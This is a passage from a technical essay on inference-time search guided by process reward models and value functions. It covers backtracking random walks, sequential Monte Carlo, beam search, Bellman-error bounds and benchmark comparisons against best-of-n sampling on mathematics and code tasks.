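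The number of attempts the search needs depends on how often the evaluator accepts a bad step. Suppose an output has 150 steps, all of which must be good, and each draw of a step is good with probability 1/2. With a perfect evaluator, the search takes 300 step draws on average. If one in ten of the steps the evaluator accepts is bad, a finished output is perfect with probability 0.9^150, or about one in 7.3 million. That is far better than the base model's one in 10^45, but the number of attempts still grows exponentially with length, by a factor of 1.11 per step instead of 2. If only one accepted step in 150 is bad, 37% of finished outputs are perfect.

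This calculation assumes that the search never undoes a step it has accepted. How much error a search can tolerate depends heavily on whether it can backtrack or keep other prefixes that avoided the mistake.

### How small errors grow

Two examples from Rohatgi and colleagues show what goes wrong when a search samples one step at a time and never goes back. In the first, each letter of an output is a, b or c with equal probability, and the output is acceptable if it contains no c. An acceptable prefix with m letters still to come has the value (2/3)^m. Suppose the evaluator gets these values right, except that it overrates prefixes ending in a by 10%. Stepwise sampling then picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%.

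Over 100 letters this is hard to notice, because the output contains 52.4 a's on average instead of 50, with a standard deviation of 5. Over 10,000 letters it contains about 5,238 on average instead of 5,000, with a standard deviation of only 50. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outputs, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1. Here it is about 0.19 for 100 letters and 0.98 for 10,000. The bias grows in proportion to the length, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length, so any fixed error becomes detectable in a long enough output.

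Every output in this example is still acceptable, because the evaluator gives zero to any prefix that contains a c. The evaluator's errors therefore don't matter to someone who only wants a string without a c. But they make the sampling unfair, since a string of 100 a's comes out about 105 times as often as it would with the right values. A guaranteed bound on expected harm that relies on fair sampling would be too low by that factor.

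In the other example, the evaluator's errors harm the searcher's own goal too. The base model flips fair coins, and the searcher wants each step to be a one with probability 73%. The evaluator is one step late, so it gives each prefix the correct value of the prefix without its last step. Its scores are always within a factor of 1.86 of the correct values. But extending a prefix with a one or a zero gives the same score, so stepwise sampling cannot favor ones and returns base-model outputs, in which half the steps are ones on average. Their KL divergence from the distribution the searcher wants is 0.12 nats per step, or 12 nats after 100 steps.

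The late score still shows whether the previous step was good. In the toy task, beam search with four prefixes recovered most of the loss using a similarly late score. A search with a single prefix can use the late score only by backtracking.

### A walk that can take steps back

Rohatgi and colleagues' random walk over prefixes, which they call VGB, does this. It generalizes a walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum devised in 1989 for sampling solutions to a problem when one can only estimate how many there are. Write V̂ for the evaluator's score, to distinguish it from the true value V. At each prefix, the possible moves have these weights:

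$$\text{append step } z:\;\; \pi(z \mid \text{prefix})\,\hat V(\text{prefix}, z) \qquad\qquad \text{delete the last step}:\;\; \hat V(\text{prefix})$$

Half the time the walk stays where it is, which ensures that it converges. Otherwise it picks a move with probability proportional to its weight. The late evaluator scores a step too late to help choose it but in time to help undo it, so 65% of the moves made just after a zero delete that zero, while only 41% of the moves made just after a one delete that one.

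The walk also produces finished outputs in the right proportions, even when the intermediate scores are wrong. The prefixes form a tree in which the link between each prefix and its parent has weight π(prefix) × V̂(prefix), where π(prefix) is the probability that the base model starts with that prefix. The rule above chooses among the links at the current prefix in proportion to their weights. In the long run, the walk spends time at each prefix in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished output y has only one link, so its share of the time is proportional to π(y) × V̂(y). This is the desired distribution if the final score is exact. Errors at unfinished prefixes affect only how long the walk takes to settle.

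Suppose every intermediate score is correct to within a factor F. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the walk comes close to its long-run behaviour after about H²F⁴ moves, leaving out constants and logarithms. For H = 150 steps and F = 2, H²F⁴ is 360,000. The walk may stop at an unfinished prefix. It stops at a finished output with probability at least 1/(8FH), so getting one may take on the order of H runs, or about H³ moves in total. Making the walk stay longer at finished outputs reduces the total to about H². If there are too many possible next steps to list, each move also takes a number of draws proportional to the single-step coverage ratio C_step.

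None of these quantities is exponential in H, so a searcher who can backtrack and score finished outputs exactly keeps the exponential saving even when the process evaluator is off by a constant factor. Without exact final scores, the walk cannot reach the target distribution, but its error still doesn't grow with output length, unlike the error of stepwise sampling.

Requiring every score to lie within a factor F is strict, since a learned evaluator may be badly wrong about a few prefixes. Rohatgi and colleagues have a second theorem for evaluators that are accurate only on average over the prefixes of wanted outputs. It guarantees only that the walk gives most wanted outputs at least a fraction of their proper probability, and this fraction shrinks in proportion to 1/H. A searcher who can score finished outputs can compensate by running the walk on the order of H times and keeping the best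 result. The number of moves in this theorem grows with H⁵, which for 150 steps is 76 billion before any other factors. Rohatgi and colleagues did not try to reduce the exponent, so this figure reflects their proof more than the number of moves the algorithm needs.

### The price of an error at every step

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, instead measure how far an approximate evaluator's scores break a rule that true values obey. The true value of a prefix equals the average value of its one-step extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. They define the *Bellman error* ε so that 1 + ε is the largest factor by which a prefix's score differs from the weighted average score of its extensions. They write L for the largest factor by which a single step can raise or lower the score.

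The lower bounds apply to any method that draws next steps from the base model, queries the evaluator on prefixes, and returns only outputs whose steps it has explored. If all that is known about the evaluator is L, a method that always comes within total variation distance 1/3 of the target distribution needs time at least on the order of L^(2H/3). If the Bellman error is also at most ε, the bound falls to (1 + ε)^(2H/3). In the proof, the outputs that carry most of the target probability are in one of exponentially many places that look alike to the method, so it usually misses them if it has a limited number of tries.

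| Assumption | 150 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No useful guidance, L = 2 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 1.6 × 10^60 |
| Bellman error of 0.1 | 14,000 | 190 million |
| Bellman error of 1/H | 1.9 | 1.9 |

These figures omit an unknown constant, so they show how the number of draws grows but not the number itself. In the middle row, doubling the length squares the figure, just as it does without guidance. The exponential growth disappears only when the error shrinks in proportion to 1/H as outputs get longer.

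The bounds are easier to compare with a sample cap when expressed in bits. The 14,000 in the table is 2^13.75, so an evaluator with a Bellman error of 10% at each of 150 steps can miss nearly 14 bits of selection. The searcher then needs as many samples to recover those bits as it would if it could judge only whole outputs. With a Bellman error of 1/150, the evaluator misses about one bit.

In the other direction, Zhu and Lu prove that sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), the method that extends and resamples a population of prefixes, gets within a distance δ of the wanted distribution if the number of particles is at least

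$$N = \frac{L^6\, H\, (1+\varepsilon)^{6(H-1)}}{2\delta}$$

With ε = 1/H, the power of 1 + ε stays below e^6, or about 403, however long the output is. The number of particles then grows in proportion to H and the number of step draws in proportion to H². The lower bound allows this polynomial growth.

But the formula gives large particle counts. For 150 steps, L = 2 and δ = 0.1, it gives 18 million particles at an error of 1/150 and about 5 × 10^41 at an error of 0.1. The lower bound at an error of 0.1 is of the order of 14,000, so the two results together determine almost nothing about an evaluator with errors of 10% per step. The formula is also far from tight. It gives 48,000 particles when the evaluator is exact, although stepwise rejection then needs only one prefix.

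Sampling with a single prefix requires a more accurate evaluator. Zhu and Lu bound the total variation distance between the sampled and wanted distributions by 2Hε, where H is the number of steps and ε is the evaluator's error. For this bound to guarantee a distance of at most 0.1 over 150 steps, ε must be at most 1 in 3,000. At an error of 1 in 150, the bound is 2, which guarantees nothing because the distance never exceeds 1.

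They also describe a way to correct the single-prefix method without backtracking. It generates a complete output step by step, picking each step from a pool of candidates with probability proportional to their scores, and records how much this selection distorts the output's probability. It then generates another output the same way and switches to it with a probability chosen to cancel the distortion, otherwise keeping the old one. At a Bellman error of order 1/H, the total work grows roughly as LH³. Each further round reduces the remaining error by a constant factor, whereas SMC needs ten times as many particles to cut its guaranteed error to a tenth.

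### Many prefixes at once

SMC can tolerate more error than Zhu and Lu's formula suggests. Golowich and colleagues measure the evaluator's accuracy by averaging over prefixes of wanted outputs of a given length:

$$D = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\hat V}{V}\right] \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{V}{\hat V}\right] - 1$$

D is the *chi-square divergence* between the distribution of prefixes that SMC should carry at that point and the distribution that the evaluator's scores imply. It is zero if all scores are off by the same factor. If half the scores are double what they should be and the other half are half what they should be, both averages are 1.25 and D is 0.56.

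Provided D stays below some limit at every length, the total variation distance between SMC's output and the wanted distribution is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{H^2\, C_{\text{step}}\,(1+D)}{N}}$$

For 150 steps, C_step = 2 and a distance of 0.1, the bound calls for 4.5 million particles with an exact evaluator and 7 million with one whose scores are wrong by a factor of two. An error that large therefore raises the bound by only 56%. With 7 million particles, the search makes about a billion step draws, but it can make them in 150 parallel rounds.

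Rare but gross errors need a separate theorem, because a few wanted prefixes with scores near zero can make D enormous. Golowich and colleagues measure the fraction of wanted prefixes at each step that the evaluator underrates by more than a chosen factor, then add up these fractions over all steps. The error bound includes this sum, and using more particles does not remove it. If the evaluator badly underrates one wanted prefix in 10,000 at each of 150 steps, this adds at most 1.5 percentage points to the error. At one in 100, the sum is 150 percentage points, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

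SMC needs many particles partly because of the way it resamples. Golowich and colleagues' proof that it needs on the order of √H particles, even with exact values, uses a base model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability at each step and a reward that doubles with every 1. The correct probability of a 1 at each step is therefore 2/3. With 16 particles, if 8 draw a 1, the 1s have 16/24 of the total weight, which is the correct 66.7%. If 10 draw a 1, they have 20/26, or 76.9%, and if 6 do, they have 12/22, or 54.5%. The last two average only 65.7%, because a particle that draws a 1 gains less when many others have also drawn a 1.

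Averaged over all possible rounds, sixteen particles produce a one about 65.7% of the time. This shifts the expected number of ones by a quarter of a standard deviation over 150 steps and by two standard deviations over 10,000. To keep the shift small compared with the random variation, the number of particles must grow with √H, where H is the number of steps.

The modified algorithm accepts or rejects each extension separately, which removes this competition. Its error bound is H√(D/N), which is zero for an exact evaluator, even with one particle. For the evaluator that is wrong by a factor of two, the bound requires 1.3 million particles instead of 7 million, though each particle takes several draws per step.

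Golowich and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can make do with a fixed number of particles for outputs of every length. The result covers *myopic* methods, which choose the prefixes to carry at each step without using scores from later steps. SMC and its modified version are both myopic. Even if the scores are always within a factor of e³, or about 20, and C_step is only 2, a myopic method needs more than

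$$\frac{\ln H}{4 \ln \ln H}$$

particles once H is large enough. With fewer, there are cases where it almost never returns outputs that should appear at least half the time. An evaluator with bounded errors thus costs a myopic search more as outputs get longer, while an exact one doesn't.

This bound is negligible in practice. It is below one particle for 150 steps and reaches ten only for outputs of about 10^93 steps. When the evaluator is imperfect, the number of particles the known algorithms use grows at least in proportion to H, so the true requirement may lie anywhere between the bound and that number. Golowich and colleagues leave open how much a search could save by looking ahead.

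### Wrong values and inconsistent values

Zhu and Lu conclude that avoiding the need for exponentially many samples requires a Bellman error of order 1/H, while VGB and SMC have polynomial guarantees for evaluators that are wrong by a factor of two at every length. These results are compatible because Bellman error measures inconsistency between successive values, whereas the factor of two is an error in each prefix's value.

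| Evaluator | Largest error in a value | Largest Bellman error | Single-prefix sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values tripled | Factor of 3 | None | Exact |
| 10% too high after an a | Factor of 1.1 | 5% | Drifts further off with length |
| One step late | Factor of 1.86 | 86% | Returns base-model outputs |

Tripling every value doesn't change the result, because stepwise sampling uses only ratios between values. More generally, if an evaluator is perfectly consistent, its scores are the exact values for some final score, though perhaps not the one the searcher wanted. Stepwise sampling then exactly reproduces the target set by that final score. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance between this target and the right one depends only on how wrong the evaluator is, not on the number of steps.

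The late evaluator is highly inconsistent, with a Bellman error of 86%. For that error and 150 steps, Zhu and Lu's lower bound is about 10^27, yet VGB can use this evaluator with polynomial computation. These results are compatible because the lower bound applies to methods that must work with *every* evaluator whose Bellman error is that large. The worst of these evaluators have errors that accumulate over the remaining steps, whereas the late evaluator's errors cancel, leaving its scores off by one step's worth of information however many steps remain.

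If the final scores are exact and the Bellman error is ε, the score of a prefix one step from the end is wrong by a factor of at most 1 + ε, that of a prefix two steps from the end by at most (1 + ε)², and so on. Over 150 steps, a Bellman error of 10% can compound to a factor of 1.6 million, while an error of 1/150 compounds to at most a factor of e, or about 2.72.

A Bellman error of order 1/H guarantees that all values are correct to within a constant factor, which is all VGB needs to succeed with polynomially many samples. The reverse is not true, because values correct to within a factor F can still have a Bellman error as large as F² − 1. Constant-factor accuracy is therefore the weaker requirement. Zhu and Lu's stricter condition is necessary only if we know nothing about the evaluator except the size of its Bellman error.

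Developers can aim for either property. Zhu and Lu point out that training an evaluator to predict final scores from prefixes, as most PRMs trained on completions do, aims to reduce the error in the values. Some reinforcement-learning methods instead penalize disagreement between successive values. An evaluator can also be built so that it is consistent whatever it learns. According to Rohatgi and colleagues, this may explain why such *implicit* value functions seem to guide single steps better than explicit ones, although they may be harder to learn.

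### Accuracy where the search will go

Accuracy within a constant factor is a demanding standard when the true value is very small. Suppose the only acceptable output is one particular string of 40 bits, and the base model generates each bit independently and uniformly at random. Rohatgi and colleagues consider an evaluator that gives zero to every prefix in the first half and exact values in the second half. The largest value it gets wrong is 2^-20, so its error never exceeds about one in a million. If a developer tested it on the base model's outputs, the average squared error at each position would be below 10^-18.

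It is still useless for the first twenty steps, because every score is zero until the searcher has guessed twenty bits correctly, which takes about a million attempts. The usual way to train a PRM on completions minimizes squared error, and this evaluator's squared error is almost zero.

Adding a suitable constant to every score can make the evaluator accurate enough for VGB's average-case guarantee, because it keeps promising prefixes from getting a score near zero. This works if the evaluator's absolute error is small compared with the base model's overall chance of success on the prompt. That chance is 2^-k for a task that takes k bits of selection, so the permitted absolute error shrinks exponentially as k grows.

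An evaluator that is accurate on average can also fail if the average is over the wrong prefixes. In another of Rohatgi and colleagues' constructions, all wanted outputs are 40 bits long and begin with twenty zeros, and half of the wanted probability belongs to a single secret continuation. The evaluator is exact up to the twentieth bit and then gives every continuation the same score. Only one in a million of the base model's outputs begins with twenty zeros, so even the average *relative* error over its outputs is about one in a million. But the evaluator quickly guides the search to the twenty zeros, and the search then has to choose among a million continuations without guidance.

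The more bits selection supplies, the less a test on ordinary outputs reveals about the evaluator's accuracy on prefixes that lead to wanted outputs. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a small mean squared error in the *logarithm* of the value isn't enough either, even on both the base model's outputs and the wanted ones. A small fraction of prefixes can contribute little to this average and still lead to a large share of the wanted outputs.

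### Exact values that mislead beam search

A perfectly accurate evaluator can also fail if it measures a different quantity from the one the search needs. In the earlier example with two openings, a beam discarded the better one because its average was slightly lower. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case where a search that makes this mistake needs exponentially many samples.

Each output in this example is 40 bits, each set by a fair coin flip. An output scores 1 if its first bit and its last twenty bits are all zeros. It scores 2^-19, or about two millionths, if its first bit is a one. All other outputs score zero. The exact value of any prefix that starts with a one is 2^-19. The exact value of a prefix of up to twenty bits that starts with a zero is 2^-20, because about one in a million of its completions scores 1.

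Every prefix that starts with a one therefore ranks above every prefix that starts with a zero through the halfway point, when there are 524,288 prefixes that start with a one. A beam no wider than that discards every prefix that starts with a zero and ends with a score of two millionths. In general, the beam must be wider than 2^(H/2−1) to avoid this, which is exponential in the length. Drawing whole outputs would find a score of 1 about once in two million attempts, so beam search saves little or nothing here.

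Stepwise sampling does well with the same evaluator. Opening with 0 has half the value of opening with 1, so the sampler starts with 0 a third of the time. In the second half, the values then lead it to reject every 1. Each output takes about 80 step draws and a third of the outputs score 1, so each success takes about 240 draws.

Beam search needs an evaluator that estimates the *best* score any completion can reach. This score is 1 for a prefix that starts with a zero and two millionths for one that starts with a one, so with this evaluator, a beam that kept a single prefix would find the best output. But averaging completions' scores doesn't estimate the best score, and a developer who sampled completions to find the best one would again need about a million attempts.

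Some quantities between the average and the best score give high scores extra weight by averaging an exponential of the score. They help only if the extra weight is large enough. In a variant of the example, outputs that start with a one score 1/2, and the evaluator gives the exact average of e^(26.3 × score). Prefixes that start with a one still have twice the value of the others, so a beam of fewer than half a million prefixes ends with a score of 1/2. Raising the multiplier from 26.3 to 28 reverses the order, and the beam then keeps the prefixes that lead to a score of 1. The multiplier needed grows in proportion to the length of the output. If it is slightly too small, beam search needs an exponentially large beam even with an exact evaluator.

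## What experiments show when the evaluator is learned

With a learned evaluator, stepwise search often beats choosing among whole outputs at small budgets, but only by a few percentage points or a small factor in samples, which is far less than the exponential saving. At larger budgets, the results are mixed. Most experiments use mathematics problems with known answers, so researchers can check true quality directly. The models are small, mostly with one to seven billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence of how much the largest current systems would gain.

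### Backtracking on a narrow task

In their most realistic experiment, Botta and colleagues had CodeLlama, a seven-billion-parameter code model, write tests for a Python function that appends an item to a list. They asked for 800 tests and counted the distinct correct ones. The search could backtrack up to four times per completion, by four tokens each time. This adds at most 16 generator calls to a completion of up to 384 tokens, so the search generated hardly more text than a single plain sample.

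| Method | Distinct correct tests |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 66.0% |
| Backtracking, random evaluator | 66.3% |
| Backtracking, trained evaluator | 71.4% |
| Backtracking, perfect evaluator | 71.9% |
| Best of 2 candidates for each line | 68.4% |
| Best of 4 candidates for each line | 62.3% |
| Best of 8 candidates for each line | 55.9% |

The trained evaluator, a single layer on top of CodeLlama's internal representations, judged 96% of held-out prefixes correctly. A perfect rule-based evaluator did hardly better, so the trained evaluator's errors had almost no effect here. A random evaluator gave no real gain, so the improvement came from the trained evaluator's judgments, not from rewriting a few tokens.

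The 5.4-point gain over plain sampling is only slightly larger than the plain-sampling figure's standard error of 4.2 points. The gain was much clearer when the generator sampled more randomly, at a higher temperature and with no cut-off for improbable tokens. Backtracking then raised the result from 26.9% to 44.0%, with standard errors below three points.

Choosing among several candidates for each line took more draws, and with four or eight candidates it did worse than plain sampling. Some of that decline may come from lost variety, since repeated tests don't count. The main comparison leaves out best-of-n over complete answers, so it shows an advantage only over plain sampling and line-by-line selection.

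On the bracket-matching task, four backtracks cut errors on 10,000 unusual prompts from about 462 to 200. When the generator already avoided improbable tokens, the reduction was smaller, from 240 to 179.

### Particle methods against best-of-n

On mathematics, the best evidence for stepwise search comes from particle methods. In *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs*, Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) run sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) and score the prefixes with a PRM. They argue that beam search treats the scores as exact, whereas under random resampling a prefix that the PRM underrates still has some chance of surviving.

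They tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 harder ones. They report that accuracy improved with the budget 4 to 16 times faster than with earlier search-based methods, in which they include best-of-n. With 4 particles, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct overtook OpenAI's GPT-4o, and with 32 the seven-billion-parameter version matched o1-preview on MATH500. Of these results, only the factor of 4 to 16 bears on a sample cap. It amounts to two to four bits, while a perfect process evaluator could save tens of bits on a long output.

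A method can also improve average accuracy while doing worse on many individual problems. Golowich and colleagues checked for this by running SMC and best-of-n a hundred times each on every MATH500 problem. Both methods used a budget of 32, the same small Qwen2.5 generator, and the same seven-billion-parameter PRM, which also picked the final answer. On the vast majority of problems, SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-n. Results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems were similar.

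Other comparisons show a smaller lead. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, ran two Qwen2.5 generators on random subsets of 128 problems from four mathematics benchmarks. These are the results for MATH500 and for DeepMath, a harder set:

| Method | MATH500, 1.5B | MATH500, 7B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B |
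|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 45.3% | 60.9% | 10.2% | 23.4% |
| Best-of-n | 57.8% | 68.0% | 20.3% | 32.0% |
| Beam search | 62.5% | 66.4% | 21.1% | 32.0% |
| Particle filtering | 60.2% | 70.3% | 22.7% | 34.4% |

Particle filtering (another name for SMC) beat best-of-n in seven of the eight combinations of generator and benchmark, but never by more than about three problems out of 128. Beam search beat best-of-n in four, tied in one and lost in three. Differences this small could easily change with another random subset. Most of the improvement over a single sample came from having several candidates, and judging them early added comparatively little.

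The gains may be larger on code. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues report that their particle method beat the strongest sampling baselines by 9.1% to 15.3% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, across three seven-billion-parameter models. Qwen2.5-7B reached 87.8% on HumanEval and 78.4% on MATH500. Their method also uses rollouts, so it generates more text than the number of particles suggests.

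### What equal cost means

Puri and colleagues point out that N particles take as much generation as N complete answers, provided the system stores its computations for shared prefixes. But stepwise search can require more evaluation. In best-of-n, the evaluator reads each answer once, at the end. If a stepwise searcher's evaluator rereads the whole prefix at each of 20 equal steps, it reads 10.5 times as much text. Storing the evaluator's computations avoids most of this, but a developer has to build the system to do so.

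Scoring with the PRM also takes considerable computation. In the experiments of Golowich and colleagues and of Giannone and colleagues, the PRM had seven billion parameters and most of the generators were considerably smaller. Comparing 32 particles with 32 samples therefore matches the number of draws, as a sample cap would, but not necessarily the computation.

### Better answers from a worse fit

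The guarantees on how closely SMC's outputs match the target distribution get stronger as the evaluator's scores approach the true values. Golowich and colleagues tested this prediction on a small model's response distributions for different prompts, which they could compute exactly. As predicted, SMC's sampling error was larger when the evaluator's implied distribution was further from the correct one.

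On mathematics, by contrast, accuracy was often higher when the PRM's scores fitted the true values less well. The researchers tested this on ten MATH500 problems by varying a parameter that pushes the PRM's probabilities towards 0 and 1. They measured the accuracy of a randomly chosen final particle, so the higher accuracy didn't come from the PRM picking the best answer at the end.

For example, suppose two prefixes have scores of 0.6 and 0.3, which correctly estimate their chances of success. Fair sampling should favour the first by a factor of two. Multiplying the log-odds by four turns the scores into about 0.84 and 0.03, which favours the first by a factor of more than 25. The search now explores too few solutions that begin with the second prefix, so its outputs no longer represent all the correct solutions. But it also uses fewer particles on prefixes that usually fail, which helps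 someone who needs only one correct answer.

Golowich and colleagues suspect that this explanation is right and conclude that a better theory should require only that the search cover some of the correct outputs. A search can therefore do well with scores that would fail the accuracy conditions for fair sampling. This weakens the case for relying on evaluator errors to limit a search, at least when any correct answer will do.

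### Falling behind repeated sampling

Snell and colleagues reported in 2024 that beam search guided by a PRM beat best-of-n at small budgets but lost its advantage at larger ones. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) studied this pattern in detail in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. They tested Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators on MATH500 and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They used two kinds of process evaluator, a value model trained on final outcomes and a PRM trained on labels for individual steps.

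The beam search drew eight candidates at each step for every path it kept. Yu and colleagues measured coverage, the fraction of problems with at least one correct answer among the finished paths, and compared it with the coverage of the same number of independent samples. On GSM8K, PRM-guided search was more than 20 percentage points ahead with one finished path, but it had fallen behind at 16 paths and trailed by about five points at 32. On MATH500, independent samples overtook search guided by the value model at four paths and led by about 20 points at 32.

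The reversal was worse on harder problems. The next table shows guided search's lead over independent sampling for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points of coverage. The last row shows results when the training data contained no problems of the hardest level.

| MATH difficulty | Value model, 1 path | Value model, 32 paths | PRM, 1 path | PRM, 32 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
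| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, new to the evaluator | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

These comparisons use equal numbers of finished paths rather than equal numbers of draws, which favors the search. A search that finishes one path with eight candidates per step generates about as much text as eight complete samples. On MATH500, four independent samples already matched the coverage of the value model's search with four paths, so eight samples must cover more problems than a single guided path. At equal numbers of draws, that search was probably never ahead in coverage.

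But coverage measures success only if the searcher can recognize a right answer, as it can when a machine checks proofs or programs. On other tasks, the searcher must still choose among eight sampled answers, while a single guided path produces only one. Coverage is also higher when the samples vary more, and beam search reduces variety by dropping most of its prefixes.

To find out why the searches failed, Yu and colleagues completed each candidate prefix up to 16 times and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the value model's failures, there was a step where the generator produced at least one valid prefix but the search dropped all the valid ones.

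On the hardest problems unseen in training, the evaluator ranked candidates so poorly that nearly random selection did better. Yu and colleagues replaced the ranking with random selection weighted by score, at several temperatures. At the highest temperature, a candidate with a score of 1 is only about 10% more likely to be picked than one with a score of 0, yet this method kept a valid prefix among the candidates 11.2 percentage points more often than ranking did.

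The search kept 8 of 64 candidates. If one candidate in ten is valid, 8 chosen at random will include at least one valid candidate about 57% of the time. A ranking can do worse than this if its errors favour one kind of mistake, because candidates with that mistake can fill all 8 places.

### Confidence too early

Particle methods already choose at random, but they can still lose variety within a few steps. Giannone and colleagues trace this to the PRM's early scores. For 128 MATH500 problems, they compared the PRM's scores for 1,000-token prefixes with the fraction of completions that were correct. The PRM consistently overestimated the prefixes' chances of success.

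A uniform overestimate would do no harm, but the scores also differ too much from one another. The first steps of a solution are weak evidence of whether it will succeed, so early scores should be nearly equal. When they aren't, resampling copies a few prefixes many times and deletes the rest with little basis.

How quickly particles come to share an ancestor depends on the effective sample size, which measures how even their weights are. In ordinary resampling, the probability that two survivors are copies of the same prefix is one divided by the effective sample size. With 32 equally weighted particles, this is 1/32 per round, and two particles have a 73% chance of still having separate ancestries after ten rounds. If overconfident scores reduce the effective sample size to 4, the probability rises to 1/4 per round, and the chance of separate ancestries after ten rounds falls to 6%. The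 search then explores little more than one solution, even though it still carries 32 particles.

Giannone and colleagues' remedy flattens the resampling probabilities when the effective sample size falls to half the number of particles or less, but only during the first half of the search. A variant also draws one extra step from each particle each time, scores it and then discards it. On MATH500, the basic remedy raised the smaller generator's accuracy from 60.2% to 66.4%, a gain of eight problems out of 128. The larger generator solved only one more problem. On the 2025 AIME, with the newer generator Qwen3-1.7B, both versions beat standard particle filtering at every budget from 2 to 32 particles.

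So changing how the search uses the scores can recover part of the loss without changing the PRM. Loss of variety also predicts failure when the search uses no PRM. Wang, Yu and colleagues, in *Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning*, steer particles towards a sharpened version of the base model's distribution, which favours outputs that are already probable under the model. The runs whose effective sample size fell lowest were the most likely to fail. The paper reports 80.6% on MATH500 at a 128-fold budget, and further gains beyond the point where best-of-n levels off. A stepwise lead can therefore last at large budgets, at least when the guidance doesn't depend on a PRM's early scores.

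### How maximization picks out errors

An evaluator doesn't need any systematic bias for search to exploit its errors. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, model the score of a prefix as

$$\hat V = V + \beta + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

where V is the true value, β is a bias of limited size and ε is random noise, independent for each candidate. A prefix is *viable* if some completion of it reaches the right answer. A search that keeps only the top-scoring prefix goes wrong when a non-viable prefix outscores every viable one.

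Joo and Klabjan bound the probability of this from below. Suppose there are N₊ viable and N₋ non-viable candidates, and let Γ be the largest lead, in true value plus bias, that any viable prefix has over any non-viable one. For any cutoff λ, with Φ the cumulative normal distribution,

$$P(\text{wrong choice}) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{N_+}\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Gamma+\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{N_-}\right]$$

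The first factor is the probability that the noise on every viable prefix stays below the cutoff. The second is the probability that the noise on at least one non-viable prefix exceeds the cutoff plus the full lead. If both happen, a non-viable prefix scores highest.

Suppose an evaluator's scores are noisy but unbiased, and the only viable prefix leads each rival by two standard deviations of that noise. With one rival, the search picks the non-viable prefix 8% of the time. With 15 rivals, it picks a non-viable prefix 40% of the time, and with 63 rivals, 62% of the time. The evaluator is equally accurate in all three cases, but the search picks the highest score, and the largest error in a rival's favour tends to be larger when there are more rivals.

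Keeping several prefixes helps, because the search then loses the viable one only if several rivals outscore it. With 15 rivals, a search that keeps the best four loses the viable prefix only 11% of the time. But a viable prefix has to survive every pruning step, so the risk of losing it still accumulates over a long solution.

The calculation also shows when drawing more candidates should help. If one candidate in 16 is viable, a set of 64 contains about four viable ones, and the probability of picking a non-viable prefix falls to 20%, from 40% with one viable prefix among 16. Independent normal noise alone therefore doesn't make larger sets worse. They get worse when viable prefixes are so rare that extra draws add only non-viable ones, or when the errors are more harmful than the model assumes. Joo and Klabjan explicitly accept the first condition, and their proposed remedy addresses the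 second in the form of errors that similar prefixes share.

### A penalty for similar prefixes

If similar prefixes tend to share an error, a beam full of near-duplicates stakes everything on one judgment. Joo and Klabjan's *maximin* search therefore chooses a set S of prefixes that maximizes

$$\sum_{i \in S} \hat V_i \;-\; B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j \in S} K_{ij}}$$

K_ij measures how similar two prefixes are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, based on the PRM's internal representations. B sets how much error to allow for. If the evaluator's error varies smoothly across similar prefixes and B limits its overall size, the subtracted term is exactly the worst total error the set could contain, so the method picks the set with the best guaranteed total.

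The penalty is 2B for four unrelated prefixes and 4B for four identical ones. A cluster of near-duplicates is chosen only if its scores exceed those of a varied set by more than the difference in penalties.

The experiments used two generators, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, with a PRM of 1.5 billion parameters. Every method could carry 16 or 64 solutions in parallel, and the guided searches kept one candidate in four at each step. On MATH500, accuracy was as follows:

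| Generator and budget | Best-of-n | PRM beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen, 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi, 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi, 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Maximin search gained between 0.6 and 4.4 points over ordinary PRM-guided beam search and added about 0.3% to the running time at the smaller budget. Across four benchmarks, it was best or tied for best in 14 of 16 comparisons. Joo and Klabjan report an average relative gain of 17% to 35% over beam search, but the AIME sets inflate these figures because, with 30 problems and accuracies below 20%, one or two more correct answers produce a large percentage gain. Some AIME figures in the paper's text also disagree with its results table, so the MATH500 numbers are a better guide.

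A further test supports the explanation. On 100 MATH500 problems, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduced beam search's accuracy by 12.7% and maximin search's by only 1.4%.

### The budget and the pressure at each step

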